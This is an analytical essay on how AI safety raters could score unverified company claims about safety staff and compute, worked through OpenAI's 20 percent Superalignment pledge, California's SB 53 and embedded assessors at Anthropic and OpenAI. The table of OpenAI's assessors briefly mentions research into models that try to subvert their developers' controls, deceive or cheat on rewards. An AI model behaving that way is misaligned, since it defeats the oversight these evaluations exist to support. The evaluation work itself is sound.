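Information about safety resources can be sensitive too. If a company publishes that its safety work uses 10,000 chips, or 10 percent of its total, competitors learn that it has 100,000 chips. A team working on how terrorists might misuse a model may also have to keep its methods confidential. If such a team has 50 people and the rater can't confirm any of them, the company gets the same score as one with nobody doing this work.

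Companies can usually disclose part of what they keep secret, however. At least one company met each of the indicators for model weight security, so some disclosure was possible without exposing the defences. A company could also publish how many people work on misuse without describing what they do, or let an outsider confirm what share of its compute goes to safety without revealing the total. A score of zero for an unverified claim is hardest to justify when the company has offered to let someone check it and the rater has no one to send.

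### Publishing an interval

Publishing the whole interval from 0.30 to 0.90 partly answers the objection about secrecy, because a confidential effort then widens the interval instead of making the company look idle. Small companies with few documents benefit in the same way, at least until somebody uses the scores to make a decision. A buyer who follows Mushkani's advice will look at the lower end, where these companies still score badly.

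The interval doesn't account for false or padded documents, because the rater sets its lower end by assuming that all the accepted evidence is accurate. If 20 of the 40 people on a published safety team list actually work on marketing, the true number is below the interval.

It is also unclear what the upper end of a headcount interval should be. The AI Pluralism Index avoids the question by putting every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, so the upper end is the same for a company that claims 100 safety staff and a company that says nothing. If the rater instead uses the company's claim as the upper end, the interval for the company in the earlier example runs from 40 to 100, and the company could stretch it to 800 by claiming 800 people. Readers who looked at the midpoint would reward the exaggeration, because the midpoint again gives half credit for unconfirmed staff.

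A rater could also report missing evidence in words. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) proposes a qualitative framework that includes the finding "Unknown", for when the auditor has too little evidence to classify a practice. Each finding comes with a supporting document and a note on its limitations. A safety rater could mark a company's headcount as "partially documented" and its compute share as "unknown", so that readers don't mistake either for a zero. But a rater who wants an overall grade, as the Future of Life Institute does, would have to convert those words into numbers before averaging them.

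## What can corroborate a claim about safety staff or compute

Discounting unconfirmed claims, or ignoring them, is fair to honest companies only if they have some way to back up what they say. Outsiders can find evidence about safety staff fairly easily, though most of it is imprecise. Nearly all the evidence about safety compute is inside the companies. The possible sources, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

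| Source | Safety staff | Safety compute | Independence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and author lists | A minimum number of names | Almost nothing | Low, as companies choose what to publish | Months |
| Public staff profiles | A rough count | Nothing | Moderate, as staff write their own | Weeks to months |
| Former employees and the press | Team sizes and departures | Rough shares | High, though sources may hold grudges | Months to years |
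| Statements under legal penalty | An exact figure, if the company gives one | An exact figure, if the company gives one | None, but lying costs more | None for the statement, possibly years for a lawsuit |
| Inspection from inside | Personnel records | Logs of which jobs ran on which chips | Depends on the contract | Weeks to months |

The order holds better for compute than for staff. A rater can count staff names online without anyone's permission, but a legal filing includes a safety headcount only if the company chooses to report one.

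### Papers and staff profiles

A rater can use a paper's author list to estimate the minimum size of a safety team, but the actual team may be much larger. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI's Superalignment team published in December 2023, had twelve authors, while the team had about 25 people when it closed five months later. Engineers who build filters and monitors publish even less than researchers do. Author lists can also overstate headcount because they include interns, outside academics and people who have since left.

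Papers reveal very little about how much compute a safety team has. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes using a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. Readers could tell from this that the team had access to substantial computing hardware, but not whether it had 2 percent of OpenAI's chips or 20 percent.

Staff profiles on sites such as LinkedIn also cover people who don't publish, and the company has less control over these profiles. But many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic use the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on safety, and people are often slow to update their profiles after changing jobs.

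A rater can use the two lists together to confirm more names and estimate the total. Suppose papers name 40 of a company's safety staff, profiles name 50, and 25 people appear on both lists. The rater has confirmed 65 people by name. The profiles include 25 of the 40 people named in papers, or 62.5 percent. If they include the same share of all safety staff, the company has 50 / 0.625 = 80 safety staff.

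Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It probably underestimates the number of safety staff, because researchers who publish are also more likely to keep a public profile. If only 40 percent of the staff who don't publish have public profiles, there are about 62 staff who don't publish and the total is about 102. A rater with these lists could not refute a claim of 100 safety staff, but could reasonably doubt a claim of 300.

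### Former employees and OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can reveal how a company divides its compute, as they did when Fortune reported on OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. Their evidence tends to come late. Fortune's report appeared more than ten months after the pledge, and the New Yorker's estimate of 1 to 2 percent came another two years later.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff a strong reason to stay quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He said the shares he expected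 to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. Fortune had published its report two days earlier, so its sources spoke while the agreements were still formally in place. Former staff still had ordinary duties of confidentiality, which can cover how a company allocates its chips.

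Agreements like these make silence hard to interpret. Suppose five former employees know that a claim is false, and each decides independently whether to speak. If speaking puts their shares at risk and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. If speaking puts nothing at risk and each has a 40 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one speaks is 92 percent. A rater could learn much more from silence in the second case.

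Even without such agreements, press reports are more useful for refuting claims than for confirming them. Journalists are much more likely to report that a safety team was refused its chips than that it received them on schedule. The press may therefore never corroborate an honest company's claim about its compute share.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

If a company faces a legal penalty for making a false claim, the claim still rests only on the company's word, so it doesn't count as corroboration in the strict sense. But the penalty makes lying riskier, which can justify discounting the claim less.

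California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's 2025 AI law SB 53, bans frontier developers (companies that train the most advanced models) from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their published safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

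Neither ban mentions staff or compute, so whether it covers a claim about them depends on what the company says they are for. California (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. If a company says that 100 people work on "safety" when half of them moderate offensive content, the claim is probably too general to count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

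A company faces more legal risk if it claims that 100 people work on preventing its models from helping to build biological weapons when only 40 do. That claim sounds like a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and a court could easily find the difference material. The second ban would apply if a large developer falsely said that it had given its testing team all the staff its framework required.

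The same reasoning applies to compute. A false claim that 20 percent of compute went to preventing AI from escaping human control could fall under the first ban, but a false claim that it went to "responsible AI" probably would not. A pledge is harder to challenge because it isn't false when the company makes it, unless the company never meant to keep it. A later announcement that the company had kept the pledge would be a statement of fact. The good-faith exemption would still help a company that had used a broad but reasonable definition of safety.

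SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and internal governance, but not the number of safety staff or their share of compute. A company can therefore avoid the legal risk of a false headcount by not publishing one.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that spends billions on chips. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The risk that employees will report violations may be a bigger deterrent. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says they can report suspected violations to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager and certain colleagues. Raters and journalists aren't on that list, so a report might not reach the public for a long time.

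New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review describes what appears to be an earlier version, which barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the Act. A company's answer to a rater's survey isn't one of those documents. California's bans aren't limited in this way, so they could apply to a survey answer.

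The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of all frontier developers. If the ban also follows California's wording, it would cover the same few claims. The transparency report that New York requires from all these developers covers matters such as languages, release dates and intended uses, not safety staff or compute.

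### Anthropic's securities filing

Companies face greater legal risk for what they tell investors. If a company sells shares to the public using a registration statement that misstates a material fact, buyers can sue it without proving that it meant to deceive them.

American rules require these filings to describe a company's workforce, including the number of employees, to the extent that investors need to know it. The filings must also report spending on research and development. The rules don't require either figure to be split into safety and other work, so a filing can support a claim about safety resources only if the company volunteers the safety figure.

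Anthropic filed a registration statement before it listed its shares in November 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes the filing's statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, but she gives no figure from the filing for safety staff or spending. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its lawyers were evidently willing to let it discuss AI safety with investors, so a safety headcount would fit in a future filing.

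### A compute share that nobody outside has confirmed

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator given access inside a company, with some right to publish what it finds. With enough access, it could read the personnel records and job logs that would settle most claims about safety staff and compute. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in the autumn of 2026.

By then, Anthropic had published a compute share that an assessor could check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how the company allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

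This claim is much better than most because it has a denominator and a period. The denominator leaves out the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all compute would be lower. The period is also very short. If a safety team used 4 percent of the compute in each of the first twelve weeks of a quarter and 30 percent in the thirteenth, its average would be 6 percent, but a random week would almost always show 4.

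The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic also cautioned that the share doesn't directly measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. This is a fair point, but a company with a low share would also have an incentive to make it.

Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would monitor key metrics such as these. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was already working there. It spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how the company split its compute between safety and capabilities (making models more powerful). Anthropic dropped that check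 midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Bot Mutiny is a secondary source and gives no reason for the decision. Anthropic may have wanted METR to concentrate on its main question, whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR reviewed figures on training compute and staffing, so a refusal to share any resource data can't explain the dropped check. Unless METR has checked the split since, the only support for the 6 percent figure is still Anthropic's own statement.

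### How METR corrected Anthropic's account

METR's review of Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up from AI shows what an assessor can catch by reading a private report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

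The public statement was literally true of that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, and nobody with only the public report could have objected to it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This correction reached the public in November, two to three months after the report.

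Anthropic's February 2026 report summarized a survey of staff about their use of the company's model, and METR (2026) found that the summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. An assessor with access to personnel records could catch similar errors in a safety headcount, such as a team counted twice or a list that still includes people who have left.

Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

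### Access, redaction and independence at Anthropic

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It can't veto METR's reports, as it could under some earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had a veto over their review but did not use it or redact anything.

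Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, so a detailed breakdown of its chips would likely be redacted. Redaction matters less for a resourcing claim than for most of METR's work. Once a company has published a figure of 6 percent, an assessor only has to say whether the logs support it, which it can do without revealing how many chips the company has or what they were running.

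Critics question whether METR is independent enough to give that answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks many METR employees would have to step aside under the independence rules for financial auditors.

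Other evidence about METR's independence is mixed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, but it used the company's models for free. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member turned down a job offer received during talks with Anthropic about a role, and that a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the person's work. METR also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which makes deliberate favouritism less likely, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

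### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of its four assessors has a brief that covers how the company divides its staff or compute:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
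| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a monitoring test planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on rewards | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

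These briefs come from the assessors' own announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. All four briefs deal with how models behave or how OpenAI monitors them. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, including whether training rewards subversion and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

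Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot with Transluce appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves which Transluce staff may take part. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. An unredacted version of Transluce's findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

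OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. It has more control over whether Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations. If an engineer told Apollo that a safety team had received only a tenth of its promised chips, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently, even if the subject were within Apollo's brief. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could tell readers so. Most of the evidence about the 20 percent pledge is testimony of this kind, so an assessor who wanted to publish it under these terms would also need the logs.

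### Levels of assurance

Outside checks of a company's claims can involve very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

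To check a headcount, an auditor might compare the company's list of 100 safety staff with its organisation chart and interview a few of them. This modest check would catch careless counting but could miss 30 people whom the company had moved onto the chart the week before. A more demanding check would use payroll records, work logs and unannounced interviews across the year. For compute, a modest check would mean reading a summary the company prepared, while a more demanding one would require direct access to the systems that record each job.

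METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic probably belong towards the lower end of such a scale. METR had a lot of internal data, but the visit was temporary and Anthropic could decline its requests.

Raters could use these levels to decide how much an audit should count. If a rater has confirmed 40 of the 100 safety staff a company claims, and a modest audit supports the other 60, the rater might count those 60 at three-quarters of their value, for a total of 85. It might count them in full only after a more demanding audit. The three-quarters figure would be a judgement, like any other discount, but companies would have a reason to pay for the more demanding audit.

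### A compute claim that someone could check

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for checking how companies use compute, though its purpose is to verify that they have slowed AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research. Each company would log all its computing jobs in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), with details such as the type of work, user, chip, model and data for each job. In one made-up entry, a research job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The company would then weight the different kinds of chip, classify jobs as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals.

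Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. That may well be enough for their purpose, since capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute in their example. But it could be too imprecise for checking safety compute if the error is 6 percentage points of all compute, because a reported safety share of 6 percent could then be anything from 0 to 12 percent. If the error is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share is between about 5.6 and 6.4 percent.

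Their classification would also need another category to show what share of compute goes to safety. That share can't be found by subtracting capabilities research from the total, because the remainder includes serving customers, which takes 51 percent of compute in their slowed-down example.

A checkable claim about safety compute needs five parts:

| Part | Too vague to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
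| Unit | "Significant resources" | 12 million GPU-hours, converted to hours on one named chip |
| Denominator | "Our compute" | 200 million GPU-hours on all chips owned or rented, including those serving customers |
| Period | "Over the coming years" | 1 January to 31 December 2027, with a figure for each quarter |
| Definition of safety work | "AI safety" | A published list of the kinds of project that count, with a rule for work that also improves products |
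| Checker | "Independently reviewed" | A named organisation that can read the full job log and publish whether the figure is right |

The claimed safety share is 12 million of 200 million GPU-hours, or 6 percent. The checker would first have to check that the log is complete. One chip running all year provides 8,760 GPU-hours, so 200 million GPU-hours is the output of about 22,800 chips running all year. If purchase and rental records show 30,000 equivalent chips, they could have produced about 263 million. The 63 million missing from the log may be idle time or unlogged work. If it was all unlogged capabilities research, the safety share falls to 4.6 percent.

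Next, the checker would test the labels. It could draw 400 GPU-hours at random from those the company labelled as safety, so that large jobs were more likely to be picked than small ones. If 340 of the 400 met the published definition, about 85 percent of the claimed 12 million hours, or 10.2 million, would count. The safety share would then be 5.1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the range would be roughly 4.9 to 5.3 percent, assuming the log is complete. The checker should also sample jobs with other labels, in case the company missed some safety work.

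The company should label each computing job as safety or non-safety before it runs, because afterwards it could choose the labels that made the total look better. Work that serves both safety and another purpose needs a rule an outsider could apply. For example, the company might count a post-training run as safety only if the written proposal said its main purpose was to reduce a specified danger. Quarterly figures would show whether the compute arrived steadily or all at the end.

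The company could keep the size of its fleet secret by giving the two totals only to the checker and publishing just the share, the period and the definition.

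## How each rule would have scored the 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute in July 2023, none of the main safety raters had published a score. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in spring 2024, and SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute released their first ratings later that year. Testing the three rules on the pledge is therefore partly hypothetical. But people did judge the pledge informally, and many came close to giving it full credit.

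### Reactions in July 2023

OpenAI's announcement drew a long thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. One commenter felt "the most hopeful I've been in a long time", citing the 20 percent, and knew of no clearer sign that a major AI company cared about the problem. The sceptics mostly attacked the research plan. They argued about whether the compute would help, which matters only if OpenAI provides it. One doubted that OpenAI could solve the problem in four years, and another asked how the company would keep an automated researcher at human level.

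Zvi Mowshowitz called the announcement "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, though he was deeply sceptical of the research plan. He noted that a fifth of the compute secured to date would be less than a fifth of future compute, but still thought the amount far exceeded anyone's expectations. He quoted Leike, who called the commitment the largest investment in alignment ever made.

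Mowshowitz also discussed whether his readers should apply to join the team, and mentioned the compute as a reason to join for people whose ideas needed a lot of it. Anyone who took a job for that reason was relying on a claim they could not verify.

Other writers credited OpenAI with more than it had promised. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* also left out the words "secured to date" and assigned the whole 20 percent to the one team. A rater who copied either version would have recorded a promise that included 20 percent of any chips OpenAI bought later.

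A few readers discounted the pledge from the start. One expected a fifth of the July 2023 compute to be a tiny fraction of OpenAI's total four years later. Stein-Perlman made the same point in 2024 and was confused about why people saw the pledge as a big commitment. They objected to the size of the pledge, so their objection would have applied even if OpenAI had kept it.

By April 2026 Mowshowitz had changed his mind. He put the New Yorker's findings about the team under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake".

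### What the ratings recorded

AI Lab Watch came out weeks before OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. A reader soon asked Stein-Perlman whether OpenAI's score for its alignment programme should fall to zero. By July 2025 his scorecard had dropped that category, and none of the seven remaining categories measured compute.

The pledge could hardly have changed OpenAI's position on AI Lab Watch, which gave OpenAI 17 percent overall, against 21 for Google DeepMind and 5 for Meta. Safety research carried 14 percent of the weight. If the pledge had made up a tenth of that category, full credit for it would have added 1.4 points. Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining the site about seven months before the New Yorker published its figure of 1 to 2 percent in April 2026.

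The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has no indicator for compute in its Winter 2025 or Summer 2026 edition. Neither edition mentions the pledge in its key findings or recommendations to OpenAI. A reviewer may still have marked OpenAI down for it, but the published grades cover whole domains, so they can't show the effect of one promise.

The most natural place to penalise OpenAI for the pledge would have been the existential safety domain, which includes technical safety research and where OpenAI got a D+ in Summer 2026. If a D+ counts as 1.3 points, an F would have lowered the company's overall score from 2.28 to about 2.06, still just above Google DeepMind's 2.01. OpenAI would therefore have kept second place even under the harshest judgement of the pledge in that domain.

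SaferAI grades companies' safety frameworks, and a compute pledge in a blog post isn't part of one. The study of the White House commitments covered a different set of promises, so OpenAI could rank first with 83 percent without its most expensive promise being counted. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online overview, lists that score a few lines before it mentions the end of the Superalignment team.

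### Scores at four dates

To compare the rules, a rater has to apply them to the same claim, which here is that OpenAI was giving superintelligence alignment a fifth of its July 2023 compute from the start. The score is 1 if that was true and 0 if the amount fell far short. On the New Yorker's figures, the exact value was probably between 0.05 and 0.2 while the team existed, provided that OpenAI's total compute no more than doubled in that time. This is rounded down to 0 in the scores below.

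The discounted score also needs a starting point and a view of how telling each piece of evidence is. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, that 30 percent of companies would really provide this much compute. The other assumptions are:

| Date | New evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the pledge | 90% | 30% | 0.56 |
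| May 2024 | Leike's posts and Fortune's report | 5% | 50% | 0.11 |
| Summer 2024 | OpenAI tells senators that it upholds the pledge | 90% | 60% | 0.16 |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker reports 1 to 2 percent | 10% | 30% | 0.06 |

At each date, the rater multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the chance of seeing the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. In July 2023 the odds are 27 to 21, or about 1.29. The reports of May 2024 are ten times more likely if the claim is false, so the odds fall to 0.129, a probability of 0.11. The rater gives the New Yorker's report less weight than Fortune's because some of the same people may have spoken to both.

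The three rules then give:

| Rule | July 2023 | May 2024 | Summer 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Discounted credit | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Corroboration-only credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For about ten months, the full-credit rule would have scored the pledge 1 when the correct score was 0. After that, the rule gives no clear score. OpenAI had not withdrawn the pledge in May 2024, so a rater who relies only on the company's statements would have stayed at 1, while one who stops crediting a claim when credible people contradict it would have gone to 0. In the public replies to Leike that Kahn quotes, Altman and Brockman thanked him and promised to keep improving OpenAI's safety work, but neither confirmed nor denied the shortage of compute.

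This rule became harder to apply when OpenAI, in its reply to the senators, widened the purpose of the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. The rule is to believe the company, but it doesn't specify which of the company's statements to believe when they differ. If the rater accepts the later account, the Superalignment team's shortage doesn't affect the score, which stays at 1 even after the New Yorker's report. If the rater holds OpenAI to the earlier account, the score is 0.

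Discounted credit is off by 0.56 for the same ten months and then adjusts quickly. Its score rises slightly in the summer of 2024, although OpenAI gave the U.S. senators no new evidence, because of the assumption that a company is more likely to say it is keeping a promise if it is. But the senators had asked in their letter for the actual percentage if OpenAI was not honouring the commitment, and a company that had kept the promise would have had good reason to publish the amount. If 40 percent of companies that had kept such a promise would reply without a figure, compared with 60 percent of those that had not, the score falls to 0.08 instead of rising.

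The starting assumptions matter more. Under the two defensible sets of guesses from the discussion of discounting, an unchecked claim got 0.14 or 0.86 of full credit. After the reports of May 2024, the pledge gets 0.02 or 0.38. The press coverage lowers both scores a lot, but the rater who trusted OpenAI more still gives it over a third of the credit.

Corroboration-only credit would have given the pledge the right score, zero, at every date. But that score is uninformative because Fortune's report would not have changed it. In July 2023 a zero would have meant that nobody had confirmed the claim, and by May 2024 that several people had contradicted it.

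### If OpenAI had kept the pledge

Suppose instead that the team got its fifth of the July 2023 compute every year. Leike has no shortage to complain about, and Fortune has no story. OpenAI still says in the summer of 2024 that it is keeping the promise, perhaps in a progress report. The same assumptions then give very different scores for discounted credit:

| Rule | July 2023 | May 2024 | Summer 2024 | April 2026 |
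|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted credit | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Corroboration-only credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted score rises in May 2024 because ten months have passed without damaging reports, which had a 95 percent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. By April 2026 there has still been no report like the New Yorker's, so the score rises a little more.

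OpenAI's exit agreements make silence weaker evidence that the claim was true. If fear of losing shares cut the chance of a damaging report to 20 percent when the claim was false and 2 percent when it was true, the score in May 2024 would be 0.61 instead of 0.71. A report that did appear would count as much as before, because it would still be ten times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true.

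Corroboration-only credit gives the kept pledge zero on all four dates, as it did the broken one. A rater using it could not have told whether OpenAI spent perhaps a billion dollars' worth of compute on the problem or a small part of that. Its average error is 0 if OpenAI broke the pledge and 1 if OpenAI kept it. For discounted credit, the average errors are 0.22 and 0.28, respectively.

OpenAI could have avoided the zero by letting an outsider read its job logs. But in 2023 no rater had told companies what proof it would accept. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors only in November 2026, and their briefs don't cover how the company divides its compute. For most of the period, a company that kept such a pledge would have had no established way to get credit for it. The rule is easier to defend now that assessors work inside companies, because a company can ask one to check.

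### Whether anonymous sources can remove credit

It may seem inconsistent to take credit away from OpenAI because six unnamed people told a reporter that the team wasn't getting its chips, since few raters would have given the company credit if six unnamed people had said that it was.

The critical reports are stronger evidence than anonymous praise would be, however, because Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares and so had a reason to stay quiet. Employees who praise their company take no such risk, and the company can encourage them to talk. If anonymous praise had a 20 percent chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 10 percent chance when it is false, it would raise the discounted score from 0.56 to 0.72, while the critical reports lowered it to 0.11.

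OpenAI could also have easily corrected a false report by publishing the team's share of compute or showing it to the reporter in confidence. If anonymous employees had falsely praised the company, only other employees could have corrected them, at some risk to themselves.

In 2023 OpenAI's credit rested on its own announcement, which is weak support. If an auditor had instead confirmed the compute from the logs and the rater had been 95 percent sure of it, the same press reports would have lowered the rater's confidence only to 66 percent.

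Anonymous sources can be enough to remove credit that rests only on a company's word, even though they would not be enough to grant it. The rater should still set conditions, because otherwise a rival or a resentful former employee could discredit any claim. A single anonymous source that halves the odds would lower the score from 0.56 to 0.39, which justifies asking the company a question but not removing its credit. Six independent sources of that quality would divide the odds by 64. Kahn's sources knew the same team and may have shared its grievances, so the table above divides the odds by only 10.

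A reasonable standard would require several sources with direct knowledge, at least one witness on the record, and a chance for the company to answer with a figure. Fortune's report and Leike's posts together meet this standard. If the company later publishes a figure that someone can check, the rater should restore the credit.

### A promise with a due date

All these scores count the pledged compute as if it had been delivered. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating" the compute, but it did not say that the team had received any. A rater who believed every word would have known only that OpenAI intended to provide the compute over four years. Even under full credit, the score for compute delivered should have been 0.

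If raters treat the pledge this way, the three rules give the same result in July 2023. Their results first differ in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI made a claim about the present by saying it continued to uphold the commitment.

A rater should therefore keep pledges out of the score for resources and record them separately, with a due date. For this one, the record might read:

| Date | Entry |
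|---|---|
| July 2023 | Due July 2027, for superintelligence alignment. No schedule and no published baseline. |
| May 2024 | Former team leader and anonymous sources report a shortage. No response from the company to Fortune. |
| Summer 2024 | Company now describes the purpose as AI safety in general and gives no amount. |
| April 2026 | Sources put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of all compute. Fifteen months left. |

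Waiting until 2027 to judge the pledge would be too generous, since a company could get four years of goodwill while delivering nothing. The rater can instead ask for yearly milestones and announce that it will assume even delivery if the company sets none. At that rate, OpenAI should have delivered about 21 percent of the promised compute by May 2024, ten months into the four-year pledge. It would have had to show that amount or explain why it had planned a slower start.

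Giving no credit for pledges seems unlikely to deter many companies from making them. OpenAI made this one before any of these raters existed, and it had recruits and staff to impress. A rater could still give a mark for transparency to a pledge that includes a baseline, a schedule and a definition. That mark should be small enough that a company gains far more from delivering the compute than from promising it.

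The record should also preserve the pledge's original wording, because whether OpenAI kept the pledge can depend on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's figure for the compute its new monitoring adds. An overhead of 20 percent means 20 extra GPU-hours for every 100 of ordinary work, so monitoring uses a sixth of the total compute for the work it covers. If OpenAI's fleet has grown tenfold since July 2023, the compute it promised then is 2 percent of today's fleet, and monitoring would use that much if it covered 12 percent of the fleet's work. OpenAI could count this as safety compute and declare the promise kept under the 2024 description of the pledge, but most of it probably would not count under the 2023 wording.

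### How much one failed pledge can support

Kahn wrote that the findings raised doubts about whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. The findings should lower that trust somewhat, but one case is weak evidence of how often companies fail to keep their commitments. A rater who started out considering every failure rate equally likely, and then saw one pledge fail, could be 95 percent sure only that the rate was between about 16 and 99 percent.

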